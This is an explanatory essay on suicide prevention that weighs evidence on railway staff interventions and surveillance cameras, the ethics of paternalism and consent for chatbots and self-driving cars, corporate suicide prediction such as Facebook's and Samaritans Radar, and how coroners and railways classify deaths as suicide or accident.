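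The number of recorded interventions has risen. Professional Security reports 1,593 interventions by railway staff, police and the public in 2016/17, 40% more than in the previous year. In September 2025, Railway News reported 2,284 for the latest year, a rise of 18%.

But such counts depend on who counts and how. Samaritans attributes just over 900 interventions since 2010 to the staff it trained, and says many others went unrecorded. Yet Network Rail estimated that the same training had prevented more than 1,000 potential attempts in three years, according to HuffPost UK's *Samaritans Anti-Suicide Training Sees Railway Staff Intervene Hundreds Of Times*. A Network Rail spokeswoman said that more interventions were "being recorded" as more staff learned about the programme. So some of the increase in recorded interventions may reflect better record-keeping.

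Most of the 2,284 interventions probably did not prevent a death on the railway that day. If every one had, almost 2,600 people would have died there in a year without them. That is nearly nine times the highest annual total since records began in 2002, and those records include the eight years before the partnership with Samaritans started. Some of the people approached may have had no suicidal intent, and others may have changed their minds. But if even one intervention in 20 prevented a death, the programme would save about 114 lives a year. The counts are not enough to tell whether the true share is one in 20 or one in 200.

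The number of deaths does not show whether the programme works either. International Railway Journal's *British Samaritans train 15000 railway staff in suicide prevention* reports that railway suicides fell from 253 to 237 in 2016/17 while interventions rose, and that the suicide prevention lead at British Transport Police welcomed both changes. In 2024/25, deaths rose by 7% to 293 even though interventions rose too. Anyone who counts the earlier fall as proof that the programme works would also have to count this rise against it.

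Neither year proves much, because the number of people at risk also changes. The railway's share of all suicides hardly changed in 2024/25, which is consistent with the programme preventing a steady proportion of deaths or preventing none. A better test would introduce the training at different times in similar regions and compare the number of deaths, though this would be difficult in Britain now that so many staff have taken it.

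### Smart surveillance in Britain

Joyner, Cliffe and colleagues (2026), in *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, surveyed 108 British professionals about systems that might help detect people at risk. The respondents worked for councils, emergency services, the health service, the railway and other organisations. They described 72 systems, of which 48 had been put into use, 16 were being planned and eight had been planned but abandoned. The most common type was a camera activated by movement or proximity, and only 12 systems used AI to analyse video.

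Nearly all the systems depended on people. Respondents described what some of the systems did when triggered. Of those, 80% led to human action, and 58% sent an alert to a control room. Only two relied entirely on an automatic response such as a recorded message.

Respondents rated each system from 0 to 100 on how well it prevented suicide. The median rating was 50, and the middle half of the ratings ranged from about 19 to 71. Suicide prevention was the main purpose of only 12 of the 70 systems whose purpose respondents gave. Those 12 had a median rating of 74, compared with 42 for the rest, which were mostly meant to deal with crime, trespass or accidents.

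These ratings are weak evidence that the systems save lives. They are impressions, and a respondent may remember a dramatic rescue but never learn about a person the camera missed. The ratings also covered planned and abandoned systems, so some respondents were judging equipment that had never run at the site. A few respondents worked for technology or security companies. Organisations had evaluated, or planned to evaluate, 57% of the projects for which respondents gave this information, but it was unclear how far those evaluations covered suicide prevention.

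The gap between 74 and 42 also has several possible explanations. A system intended to prevent suicide may work better because its designers put the cameras in the right places and arranged for somebody to respond. But people who chose a system for that purpose may also have more faith in it, and a camera meant to enforce parking rules would deserve a low rating for suicide prevention even if it enforced those rules perfectly.

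The survey closed in January 2024, so it offers little evidence about the AI cameras available now. Better software might raise fewer false alarms, but somebody would still have to answer the real ones. Joyner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rescues or police call-outs increased after installation, but they note that there is little evidence that such systems reduce deaths. The same is true of the staff training programme.

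### What a machine can contribute

The people who carried out these rescues noticed someone, approached them and connected them with company and care. Machines seem best suited to noticing. One respondent to the British survey, whose organisation had over 8,000 cameras, thought staff were unlikely to spot an incident live. Software can at least flag which screen to watch, though how accurately it can do so is a separate question.

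Software could also call for help while a person keeps talking. Owens and colleagues interviewed members of the public who had intervened, and none had thought to call the emergency services before they approached. Calling afterwards was hard. One intervener looked down for a moment to unlock her phone, and the woman she was helping ran off. An operator who had already seen the incident could have made that call for her.

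Approaching someone is much harder for a machine, which cannot sit beside them or offer them a coat. A loudspeaker that lets an operator listen as well as talk may partly substitute for this. In the British survey, systems with two-way audio had a median rating of 80, compared with 37.5 for broadcast-only systems. That fits what survivors said about wanting a conversation, but with only eight ratings of two-way systems and six of broadcast-only ones, the sample is too small to show that two-way audio works better.

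Fully automatic messages can go wrong. *Evaluating 'Suicide Surveillance Technologies' at high-risk locations* (Cliffe, Joyner and colleagues, 2024) describes a bridge where lights displayed messages of hope as pedestrians passed. The project attracted a lot of attention, deaths at the bridge increased, and the lights eventually came down. The rise may have had other causes, but a machine that marks a place as dangerous could give someone the idea of suicide.

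However, people can sometimes help without being physically present. One person whom Cliffe and colleagues interviewed was considering suicide when a friend happened to phone. The call was infuriating at first, but they talked, and the person was later glad of it. This suggests that a machine could do some good by prompting a call, although this one helped because the caller was a friend.

A chatbot does not need to approach anyone, because the user has already started the conversation. It can also help people who would find it hard to speak aloud. Some participants in research by Mackenzie and colleagues wanted text or email services so that nobody at a busy station would overhear them. But the advice to keep things light and avoid asking why may not suit a chatbot. Owens and colleagues limited their conclusions to strangers in public places, and thought a helpline might need a different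 approach because its callers have asked to talk. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be more like one of those callers.

A chatbot also cannot offer everything that survivors valued. Several were moved because a stranger who could have walked past chose to stop, which showed them that they mattered. A program that answers every message cannot show them this, however kind its words are. This is a reason for a chatbot to help the user reach another person instead of trying to be the only support.

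Showing a helpline number is the easiest way to do that, but it may not be enough. Participants told Mackenzie and colleagues that posters with such numbers could help people at an early stage, but several thought them useless at the height of a crisis. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can stay in the conversation and ask, as the stranger did, whether there is somebody the user could ring. Similarly, a driverless car that has stopped for someone could alert a human operator, who could speak to the person or send help.

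### Alarms without responders

Critics object that an alarm achieves little if nobody can respond quickly. Many people who run these systems share this concern. In 27 of their comments to Joyner and colleagues, they stressed that the technology could only identify an incident and that staff still had to act. One thought that a response was "harder to organise than cameras". Even willing responders may give up if most alarms are false. During an earlier trial of a system for detecting trespassers, the local police muted every alert and said they would keep doing so even if the system improved.

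The objection holds for a camera that sends alerts to an empty office, but not for every alarm. A signaller can caution drivers before anyone reaches the scene, and a barrier can give somebody time to arrive. Someone who can respond may also already be nearby. In the New South Wales records that Cliffe and colleagues cite, bystanders started 22% of 635 successful interventions, stepping in directly in half of those cases and raising the alarm in the other half. This shows that raising an alarm can be useful, though the records include only successes and so do not show how often an alarm came too late.

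The link to a responder may also matter more than the device. Number-plate cameras had a median rating of only 8 in the British survey, but three respondents rated theirs 70 or more. Their sites could alert a police control room or the emergency services directly. Three opinions cannot prove the point, but they suggest that an organisation should decide who will respond before it buys the equipment.

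That decision also affects the budget. The median cost of installing a system in the survey was £25,000, based on 21 estimates, far less than the average of more than US$8 million that Hong Kong spent on screen doors for each underground station it fitted. But doors work without anyone watching them, while one respondent put the continuing cost of monitoring at £30,000. That may be worth paying at a staffed station, where somebody can walk over within a minute. On a remote stretch of line with nobody nearby, an alert would have to slow the trains or start a conversation immediately. If it could do neither, the money would probably be better spent on a fence.

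## The view that consent and privacy should limit intervention

A person in danger may want to be left alone, even when an alarm could bring someone kind and capable within a minute. People who put consent and privacy first think this wish should carry weight even when a life may be at stake. They believe a competent adult has authority over their own life and over who knows their secrets. Medical practice already reflects much of this view, since competent adults can usually refuse lifesaving treatment.

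They also consider being watched a harm in itself. A woman who knows that software reads her messages for signs of despair may leave the worst things out, which is a loss to her even if no alarm ever goes off. It also makes her harder to help, because the people trying to help depend on what she is willing to say. About 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others about them, according to *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026). If fear of an alarm raises that share, a detector that relies on people's words will find fewer of those at risk.

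Supporters of this position object to imposing help on people in a crisis. They can still want help to be easily available to everyone in a crisis, and can believe that most people who accept it will be glad they did. The position does not imply that death is the right answer to despair.

### Mill's bridge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, not merely for the adult's own good. Interfering with people for their own good is paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and is done only because whoever does it expects that person to benefit.

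Sending police to the home of an adult who has asked to be left alone, solely to protect that adult, meets all three conditions. Platform screen doors hardly meet the first, so people who hold the consent view have little reason to oppose them.

Mill tested his principle on a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. As the philosopher Michael Cholbi recounts in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, Mill thought that a bystander with no time to warn the man could seize him without really infringing his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge was only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. But Mill made an exception for children, people who were delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that stopped them thinking properly. The numb, cut-off survivors whom Owens and colleagues interviewed might well fit that description.

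Soft paternalism allows a bystander to stop the man long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. If both are true, the bystander has to let him proceed. Hard paternalism allows the bystander to stop him even then.

| | On a platform | In a driverless car | In a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm principle alone | Stop the person, because the driver and passengers could suffer harm | Brake for a pedestrian and refuse any instruction that endangers others | Offer help, decline to assist and keep a competent adult's words private |
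| Soft paternalism | Also stop the person for their own sake, until somebody has found out whether the choice is informed and voluntary | Also stop for the passenger's own sake and let a human operator talk to them | Ask what the user means, and involve others only while there is serious doubt about the user's judgement |
| Hard paternalism | Keep the person off the track for their own sake, even if the choice is informed | Prevent the passenger's death even if the choice is informed | Alert somebody even if a competent adult objects |

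The positions differ most in a chat, where nobody else is in physical danger, and barely at all on a railway platform, where an approaching train usually has a driver and passengers who could also be harmed.

Soft paternalism is also harder to apply in a chat than on a bridge, where someone can stop the man by taking his arm. A chatbot can ask a question, or it can prompt other people to intervene, which may last for hours and leave a record. An argument that justifies taking the man's arm may not justify a police visit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide suggests matching the degree of coercion to how serious the person's intention appears. According to the entry, pleading with someone or recommending counselling raises no moral problem, because neither is coercive.

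A chatbot can therefore go on encouraging an adult to seek help after they have said no, but it is unclear for how long. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down outside help up to ten times. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from almost zero to almost ten. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those. Asking takes a refusal more seriously than repeating a phone number or dropping the subject, because the user may have a reason that someone can address, such as a bad experience with a helpline.

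### Doubts about the person's judgement

The encyclopedia's entry on suicide also describes an argument for erring on the side of life. Death is irreversible, but a person who is stopped by mistake can still decide later. Many people in a crisis hope that somebody will step in. If a bystander cannot tell whether a choice is rational, it is better to risk a brief, unnecessary interruption than an irreversible mistake. Even a firm believer in consent can accept this argument, because it justifies only a short delay.

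Cholbi reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks people's ability to pursue their own ends is what matters, so others may interfere when distorted thinking leads someone to defeat their own ends, but not simply because they disapprove of those ends. Depression often distorts thinking this way, because present suffering makes it hard for people to consider what they would want later. This creates a presumption in favour of intervening, which evidence about the individual can overturn.

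Cholbi admits that his argument has a gap. Some people's despair is so deep that they no longer have any goals for a rescuer to protect, so his theory would forbid intervention in some of the most tragic cases. That seems a better reason to doubt the theory than to refuse to intervene.

Clinicians use a more practical test, decision-making capacity. Teismann and colleagues list its four parts: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a clear choice. They describe a proposal by the psychiatrists Large and Ryan that would allow coercion only when a patient lacks capacity, however high the risk appears. The test concerns how people decide, not whether others approve of the result. *Mental capacity and borderline personality disorder* points out that under the Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales,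 an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity.

In *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (2023), Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues tested 60 hospital patients with depression, 33 of whom had previously attempted suicide. Sixty percent of the patients scored below the cut-off for understanding, 53% for reasoning and 30% for appreciation. Those who had attempted suicide had a median reasoning score of 4 out of 8, compared with 7 for the others, and their scores remained lower after the researchers adjusted for the severity of their depression.

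At least 60% of the patients therefore fell short on some part of the test, but up to 40% may have passed all three of those parts. The study was small and examined decisions about treatment, not about dying. It gives good reason to doubt that someone with severe depression who may be suicidal has capacity, but not to assume that they lack it.

A crisis adds to the doubt, because hopelessness, tunnel vision and extreme psychological pain can affect how a person weighs the options. The doubt remains even when the person seems calm. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, warn hospital doctors that patients who are alert and oriented may still have significantly impaired capacity. Presumably, so may a chatbot user who writes clearly.

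*A Right Not to Be Stabilized in an Emergency?* argues that treating people over their objection after a suicide attempt sometimes violates their right against bodily invasion. That right does not count against a car that brakes or a chatbot that declines a request, since neither invades anyone's body. The paper also grants that doctors typically cannot establish in an emergency whether a patient has the capacity to decide. Clinicians find capacity hard to judge even when they can interview the patient, so a machine is poorly equipped to judge it.

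### The burden of proof

Cholbi has since made an objection to paternalism that does not depend on the value of liberty. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he grants for the sake of argument that forcing help on someone can be right, but only if it passes three tests. The person must be likely to attempt suicide, the measure must work better than one they would agree to, and it must leave them better off over their whole life. He thinks many measures fail at least one test, so people who want to intervene should have to justify it.

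There is strong evidence that suicide is hard to predict. Teismann and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 37 studies in which 5.5% of psychiatric patients classed as high-risk died by suicide over about five years. Of the patients who died by suicide, 44% had not been classed as high-risk. Prediction over shorter periods is harder still. For patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospital, Teismann and colleagues estimate about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day.

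These figures count against a program that rates users on general signs and sends police to those with high scores. They matter much less when somebody is standing on a railway track, because that person is obviously in immediate danger, whatever their long-term risk.

On the second test, Cholbi cites evidence that measures tend to work better when people agree to them. But people who accept help may differ from people who refuse it, so their better outcomes do not prove that consent helped. On the third, he argues that involuntary hospitalisation can traumatise people and lead them to lose work and friendships. These are good reasons to try a voluntary measure first, but they do not settle what to do when someone in immediate danger refuses everything.

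Teismann and colleagues describe the rival principle that a plausible and serious threat to life justifies action even if nobody can say how likely death is. Better statistics could not fully settle the choice between this principle and Cholbi's position, because they differ on whether it is worse to intervene needlessly or to fail to prevent a death.

### A passenger who wishes to die

Jamie Susskind, a barrister who writes about technology and politics, has asked whether a self-driving car should carry out a passenger's wish to die. Someone who believes in consent can say no, even if the passenger is competent and nobody else is in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a right of non-interference, which stops others getting in the way, from a claim right, which may oblige them to help. The passenger would need a claim right, and arguments for privacy do not establish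 one. A human taxi driver, for example, could refuse the same request without restraining anybody.

One reply is that a car has no conscience to protect and its owner may expect it to obey. But the people who design the car can decline to build a machine that would kill its passenger on request.

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard considers whether the moral difference between doing and allowing harm matters for self-driving cars. If it does, a car that followed a passenger's instruction to kill them would be doing harm, whereas a car that refused would at most have allowed harm if the passenger later died in some other way.

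Refusing to help with the act therefore needs much less justification than preventing it. After refusing, the car could let the passenger out, offer a call to a human operator or contact someone without the passenger's permission. Locking the doors would be detention. A person can consistently support a chatbot's refusal to help with a suicide attempt but oppose its alerting a relative, because the alert is an attempt to prevent the act.

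Even where assisted dying is lawful, the passenger is not entitled to the car's help. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, doctors generally presume that an adult can decide about medical treatment, and formally assess this ability only if they have reason to doubt it. For assisted suicide, in which somebody helps but the person carries out the final act, experts often call for a formal assessment from the start. *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide* reports that several experts who gave evidence to Britain's Commission on Assisted Dying wanted every patient who requests it to be formally assessed.

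The presumption that protects a person who wants to be left alone may therefore not be enough for a person who wants help to die. Even legal safeguards can be weak. Olié and colleagues cite Dutch psychiatric cases in which, for 55% of patients, the assessment of capacity amounted to an overall judgement. A car or a general-purpose chatbot acting alone would have no doctor to make even that judgement. A chatbot can still explain to a terminally ill patient what the law in their country allows.

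### Suicide prediction by companies

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the law professor Mason Marks described the dangers of using software to identify people at risk of suicide. He distinguished between hospitals' predictions, which use medical records, and companies' predictions, which use posts, purchases and other online behaviour. In the United States, privacy law and ethical review applied to hospitals' predictions, but companies' predictions were almost entirely unregulated. Nepal and colleagues note that California has since introduced some regulation, requiring companion chatbots from January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

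Marks's main example was Facebook, which in 2017 began using AI to scan posts for suicidal intent. By November 2018, its alerts had led to at least 3,500 visits to check on people's welfare. Facebook trained the software on posts that users reported and on its reviewers' decisions about those posts. Marks argued that the software might therefore be predicting what worries onlookers rather than who is in danger. Facebook told him that it usually did not learn how the visits ended.

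Wrong predictions can harm people. A doctor who sees a high-risk label might withhold pain relief that the patient needs. If a company sold or leaked its predictions, insurers, employers or landlords could use them to turn people away. A police visit can end in detention or violence. After Facebook reported a woman in Ohio to the police, she told officers that she had no suicidal thoughts, but they said they would take her to hospital against her will if she did not cooperate. Some countries have also treated attempted suicide as a crime, including Singapore, which has since repealed that law.

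Marks showed that these harms were possible but not how common they were. His examples of police shootings did not begin with an AI prediction, and Facebook said it never used its predictions for advertising. But part of his complaint was that the figures were missing, because a company that does not know how most of its 3,500 visits ended cannot show that they did more good than harm. He proposed moderate remedies: letting users opt out and delete predictions, banning companies from sharing predictions with third parties, and favouring "soft-touch" responses, such as a referral to counselling, over police visits.

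### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans had already met strong objections to monitoring without consent. On 29 October 2014, the charity launched Samaritans Radar, a free program that searched Twitter posts for words and phrases suggesting distress. When someone a subscriber followed wrote such a post, the program emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted people to see friends' posts that they might otherwise have missed.

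Only the subscriber had agreed to the monitoring. The people whose posts Radar searched were not told, and Twitter users generally had little control over who followed them, as Inforrm (2014) pointed out. Samaritans replied that the posts were public. But a post that a few followers might glimpse is different from one that arrives in somebody's inbox as a warning. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, some people with mental health problems felt they might have to censor themselves. Critics also feared that a stalker or bully could use the alerts to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended Radar nine days after its launch, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

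The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. It told the charity that organisations must handle people's information fairly even when it is public, in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The regulator also cited media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for each correct one. It knew of no complaint indicating that anyone had suffered damage and distress in the short time Radar operated. Radar is therefore good evidence that hidden monitoring can destroy trust, but weak evidence about how many people would have stopped posting, and it is unclear whether any alert helped someone.

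Chatbot users have at least chosen to talk to the machine, and an alert need not go to a stranger. But people may tell a chatbot things they would never post in public, so a secret alert could feel like a worse betrayal. People expect less privacy from cameras in public places, though they still expect operators to keep the footage safe. Cliffe and colleagues note that CCTV images of a suicide attempt have reached the public. They add that institutional racism may give Black communities particular reason to distrust surveillance.

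### Consent in advance

Many of these objections are weaker if a person agrees to the intervention beforehand. A user who is feeling well could allow the chatbot to contact a chosen friend in a crisis. Cholbi holds that intervening with someone's rational consent is, in an important sense, not interference. Even with consent, such alerts might not help people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader argument that would also cover people who never signed up. Since anyone can become depressed, everyone might reasonably agree to short-term intervention to find out whether they were ill. Cholbi denies that such imagined consent can justify intervention. The argument is more convincing for a brief conversation than for a week in hospital, because many people who would accept the conversation might refuse the hospital stay.

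Even when consent is real, the user may withdraw it during a crisis. If the service stops immediately, the arrangement fails when the user most needs it, but if it continues, it enforces the user's earlier decision against their present wishes.

Medicine offers only a partial model. In England and Wales, people can write an advance decision refusing certain treatments in case they later lose capacity. They must have capacity when they write it, according to *Management of patients with an advance decision and suicidal behaviour*, and some countries do not permit such documents. The earlier choice applies because the patient can no longer make a new one, whereas a chatbot user in distress may still have capacity. A service could at least ask users at sign-up how soon a later withdrawal of their choices should take effect. It could also let them name anyone it should never contact, such as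 an abusive relative.

### People who have not agreed to take part

A person can consent only for themselves. Train drivers and other motorists have not agreed to take part in a death. Drivers can suffer trauma for which, according to first-hand accounts that Cliffe and colleagues describe, no training can prepare them. Because this is harm to others, even somebody who rejects all paternalism can support stopping the person.

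Families and friends also suffer, often for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a suicide can leave relatives with grief, guilt and financial hardship, and can breach a person's duties as a parent or partner. But it concludes that because these harms vary, they show only that suicide is sometimes wrong. These harms are also a weaker basis for using force than the harm to a driver. Many private decisions, such as leaving a marriage, hurt other people deeply, and the harm principle would protect very little if that justified force.

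The driver's claim justifies keeping the person away from the train, but not detaining them once they are safe, telling their employer or keeping their name on a list. Anyone who wants to do those things for the person's own good still has to show that the person lacks capacity, has agreed, or faces a danger serious enough to override their refusal.

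## Can intent be told from accident after the event?

Software watching a platform may have only seconds to work out what someone intends. An investigator who starts after a death can have a body, witnesses, medical records, a phone and several months. The median suicide registered in England in 2024 took 199 days to register, because registration has to wait for the inquest to end (Office for National Statistics, 2025). Investigators still leave some deaths unresolved and misjudge others. Their results suggest how much a detector could achieve with less evidence and time. Developers may also use investigators' verdicts to train or test a detector.

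### What a coroner must find

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates every suspected suicide. The Chief Coroner's guidance *Conclusions* (2025) allows a finding of suicide only if the person probably died from their own deliberate act and probably intended that act to kill them. Coroners must never presume suicide, and they must not record or avoid it to suit the family.

The rule against presuming suicide matters on the railway, where suicide is by far the most common cause of death among members of the public. A coroner who relied on that fact alone would usually be right, but would record every accidental death as a suicide.

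A deliberate act is often easier to establish than the intention behind it. If the evidence shows that someone caused their own death but not that they probably meant to die, the coroner can write a short narrative explaining this. The coroner can record an accident only if the person probably did not intend to die, so a failure to prove suicide doesn't prove an accident. If the evidence supports no other conclusion, the coroner can record an open one. An open conclusion is final, but the guidance discourages it unless strictly necessary. A detector that sorts people only into "suicidal" and "not suicidal" has no equivalent of the open conclusion, though its designers could add one.

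Until July 2018, coroners could record suicide only if they were sure of it beyond reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials. The High Court then lowered the standard to the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, in a case about a man who had died in prison. The coroner had decided that the jury could not safely find suicide under the criminal standard, but the jurors stated in a narrative that he had probably intended to die. The same evidence was enough to find suicide under the lower standard.

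The UK Supreme Court upheld the lower standard of proof by three to two in *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner* (2020). Lady Arden, in the majority, reasoned that an inquest is not a criminal proceeding and that the higher standard would probably lead coroners to record too few suicides. Lord Kerr, dissenting, saw nothing wrong with treating suicide and unlawful killing as special findings that need stronger proof.

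Either standard produces errors. Suppose that 100 deaths each have a 55% chance of being suicide. Coroners who record them all as suicides will be wrong about 45 times, and those who record none will miss about 55 suicides. The lower standard gives the more accurate count here, but a family living with a wrong finding may not think that justifies it.

### Why statisticians count undetermined deaths

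A death is undetermined when the evidence does not show whether it was suicide or accident. ONS includes such deaths in its suicide figures for people aged 15 and over because it assumes they are likely suicides. If it left them out, the suicide rate would depend heavily on how much proof coroners required.

Coroners found intent in 69.0% of these combined deaths in 2001 and 81.2% in 2017, before the law changed. The share has been around 89% since 2020. Between 2017 and 2024, the rate of deaths with a finding of intent rose from 7.7 to 10.1 per 100,000 people, while the undetermined rate fell from 1.8 to 1.3. Even if the whole fall in the undetermined rate came from coroners finding intent instead, it would explain only about a fifth of the rise in findings of intent.

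The remainder may include deaths that coroners would once have called accidents, although ONS found no fall in the kinds of accidental death it examined. It may also include a real increase in suicide, since Scotland did not change its standard of proof and still recorded more probable suicides in 2018 and 2019. ONS concluded that the legal change had probably raised the recorded figures, but not by enough to break the long-term series.

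A coroner's wording can also change the official suicide count. According to the Chief Coroner, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) records a death as accidental if the coroner's narrative is ambiguous about self-harm. If the narrative clearly states that the fatal act was intentionally self-inflicted, ONS records the death as intentional self-harm, even if nobody has shown that the person wished to die. The count can therefore include a death without a proven wish to die and omit a suicide that a coroner described ambiguously.

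### The Ovenstone criteria

Railways often want to know before the inquest ends whether a death was suicide, because several suicides close together may call for quick action. Many use versions of the Ovenstone criteria, a list of signs for judging whether a death was probably suicide. The list is named after I. M. Ovenstone, who wrote about diagnosing suicide in Edinburgh in 1973.

Taylor, Knipe and Thomas (2016), in *Railway suicide in England and Wales 2000–2013*, describe the British version. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, classed a death as suicide if it found any one of six signs:

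- a suicide note
- a clear statement of suicidal intent to somebody else
- behaviour that demonstrated suicidal intent
- previous suicide attempts
- prolonged depression
- instability after recent stress, such as a breakdown.

Many people who have been depressed for a long time, or who once attempted suicide, have no wish to die on a given day. Read literally, the listed criteria would count a man with long-standing depression who slipped on an icy platform as a suicide. A careful investigator would presumably notice the ice, but the example shows why the criteria are better suited to counting many deaths than to judging one.

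The railway's count of suicides and the official count can differ widely in a single year. For 2012, RSSB recorded 229 railway suicides in England and Wales and ONS recorded 175, but for 2013 both recorded 228. Much of this variation comes from timing, because RSSB counts by the date of death and ONS by the date of registration. Timing matters less over the whole period from 2000 to 2013, because a death registered late is usually still counted in a later year. RSSB's total for the period was 2,663, about 6% above the ONS total of 2,517. The ONS total already includes undetermined deaths, so RSSB may have classed as suicide some deaths that coroners had recorded as accidents.

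The criteria can also apply after an inquest has given no firm answer and ended in an open or narrative conclusion. For reporting purposes, the rail regulator still accepts signs such as earlier attempts or prolonged depression as sufficient evidence of suspected suicide, according to the Chief Coroner's *Jury inquests*.

### TIDE, the American version

US railways could not adopt the British list unchanged. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Consistent Trespasser Intent Determination Criteria Pilot Project* (2020) explains that US health privacy law usually prevents a railway from learning about a person's mental health history, including earlier suicide attempts. Researchers at Volpe, a government transport research centre, therefore wrote the Trespasser Intent Determination and Evaluation (TIDE) criteria, which do not depend on that history.

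TIDE sorts evidence into three kinds. Direct factors, such as a suicide note, a statement of intent or explicit wording in an incident report, can settle the matter alone. Modifying behaviours count only alongside other evidence. They include signs that the person was distracted, such as wearing earphones, and reports from others that the person had seemed depressed or withdrawn. Inconclusive factors are a lack of information, or evidence of drink or drugs when there is no direct factor. The assessor then reaches a verdict of probable suicide, probable accident or inconclusive.

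The researchers applied TIDE to incidents at two railways from 2009 to 2017. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Trespasser Intent Determination and Evaluation (TIDE) Criteria* (2020) compares the results with the findings of coroners and medical examiners:

| | Deaths, official finding | Deaths, TIDE | Injuries, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 71% | 72% | 42% |
| Accident | 21% | 12% | 30% |
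| Inconclusive | 8% | 17% | 28% |

(The summary's text gives 19% for accidental deaths under TIDE, but only the 12% in its chart fits with the other figures.)

The close match on suicides is less reassuring than it looks, because the totals can match even when the two methods disagree about individual deaths. The methods also shared evidence, since the railways' files could include death certificates and police reports. Under TIDE, the word "suicide" in an incident report counts as a direct factor, so an assessor applying this rule may be repeating somebody else's judgement instead of checking it.

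The larger inconclusive group seems more informative. The researchers attributed it mainly to missing information in the incident reports. A medical examiner may have known things the railway did not, or may have been more willing to call an unexplained death an accident. If the examiner was more willing, TIDE's more cautious verdict is better, though less useful to a railway deciding where to put a fence.

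TIDE also has practical advantages. An official finding can take more than a year to reach a US railway, and coroners do not investigate injuries, so nobody would otherwise classify most survivors.

Life histories are also often missing from data outside the United States. The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Complexities of Rail Suicide Data* (2022) reviewed 49 studies from 16 countries. Only 31% included anything about the person's mental health history, and 37% included the person's behaviour at the time. Many more recorded the person's age and sex or when the incident happened.

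### The Swedish road study

Swedish researchers have measured how much a person's history can change whether a fatal road crash is judged a suicide or an accident. The Swedish Transport Administration already collected evidence about every fatal road crash, including photographs, autopsy reports, police information and a technical examination of the vehicle. In 2012, it added a psychosocial investigation of each suspected suicide. An investigator trained in behavioural and medical sciences spoke to relatives and, where possible, obtained medical records. She looked for money troubles, recent losses, mental illness, addiction, earlier suicide attempts and anything the person had said about dying.

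Andersson and Sokolowski report that four experts first classified 322 deaths from that year using only the crash database. The psychosocial investigator then joined them with her findings, and the five classified the same deaths again.

| Classification | Crash evidence only | With psychosocial investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, shown by a farewell letter or equivalent proof | 10 | 14 |
| Suicide, strongly supported | 12 | 22 |
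| Undetermined | 20 | 8 |
| Accident, strongly supported | 7 | 5 |
| Accident, certain | 273 | 273 |

The number of deaths ruled suicide rose from 22 to 36, and the number ruled undetermined fell from 20 to 8. The crash evidence was the same both times, and the verdicts changed because of information about each person's life.

The effect appears to have lasted. Suicides averaged 10% of road deaths from 2013 to 2019, compared with 6.4% from 2010 to 2012 under the older method. In a Finnish study that the researchers cite, thorough investigation similarly raised the share of deaths classed as suicide from 2.6% to 5.9%.

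There are reasons for caution. The experts knew which classification included the new evidence, and Andersson herself was the psychosocial investigator and helped make the final decisions. Evidence of depression or debt can also make an accidental death look like suicide, since some people who are depressed or in debt die in ordinary crashes. Only 14 of the 36 people had left a letter or equivalent proof. For the other 22, the experts inferred intent from indirect evidence, and no one can check whether they were right.

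Some of the 273 deaths classed as certain accidents may have been suicides. The investigator looked into a person's life only if the death already seemed suspicious, so a suicide that looked exactly like an accident would have been classed as a certain accident both times.

Even so, the figures are a rough test of the ONS practice of counting undetermined deaths as suicides. From the crash evidence alone, a statistician would have counted 22 suicides without the undetermined deaths and 42 with them. If the later verdicts were right, the true number was between 36 and 44, depending on how many of the eight unresolved deaths were suicides. Including the undetermined deaths therefore gave a much better total, at least for Swedish road deaths.

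### Where the missing suicides go

National statistics seem to suggest the opposite. Schmeckenbecher, Kapusta and colleagues (2024), in *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths*, analysed four decades of figures from Europe and North America. Each additional autopsy per 100 deaths was associated with 0.39 more recorded suicides per 100,000 people, as one would expect if autopsies uncovered hidden suicides. This association almost vanished when they adjusted for accidents, drug deaths and undetermined or ill-defined deaths. They concluded that suicides and accidents are often mistaken for each other and that suicides are also recorded as drug deaths, but they found no sign that suicides are recorded as undetermined deaths.

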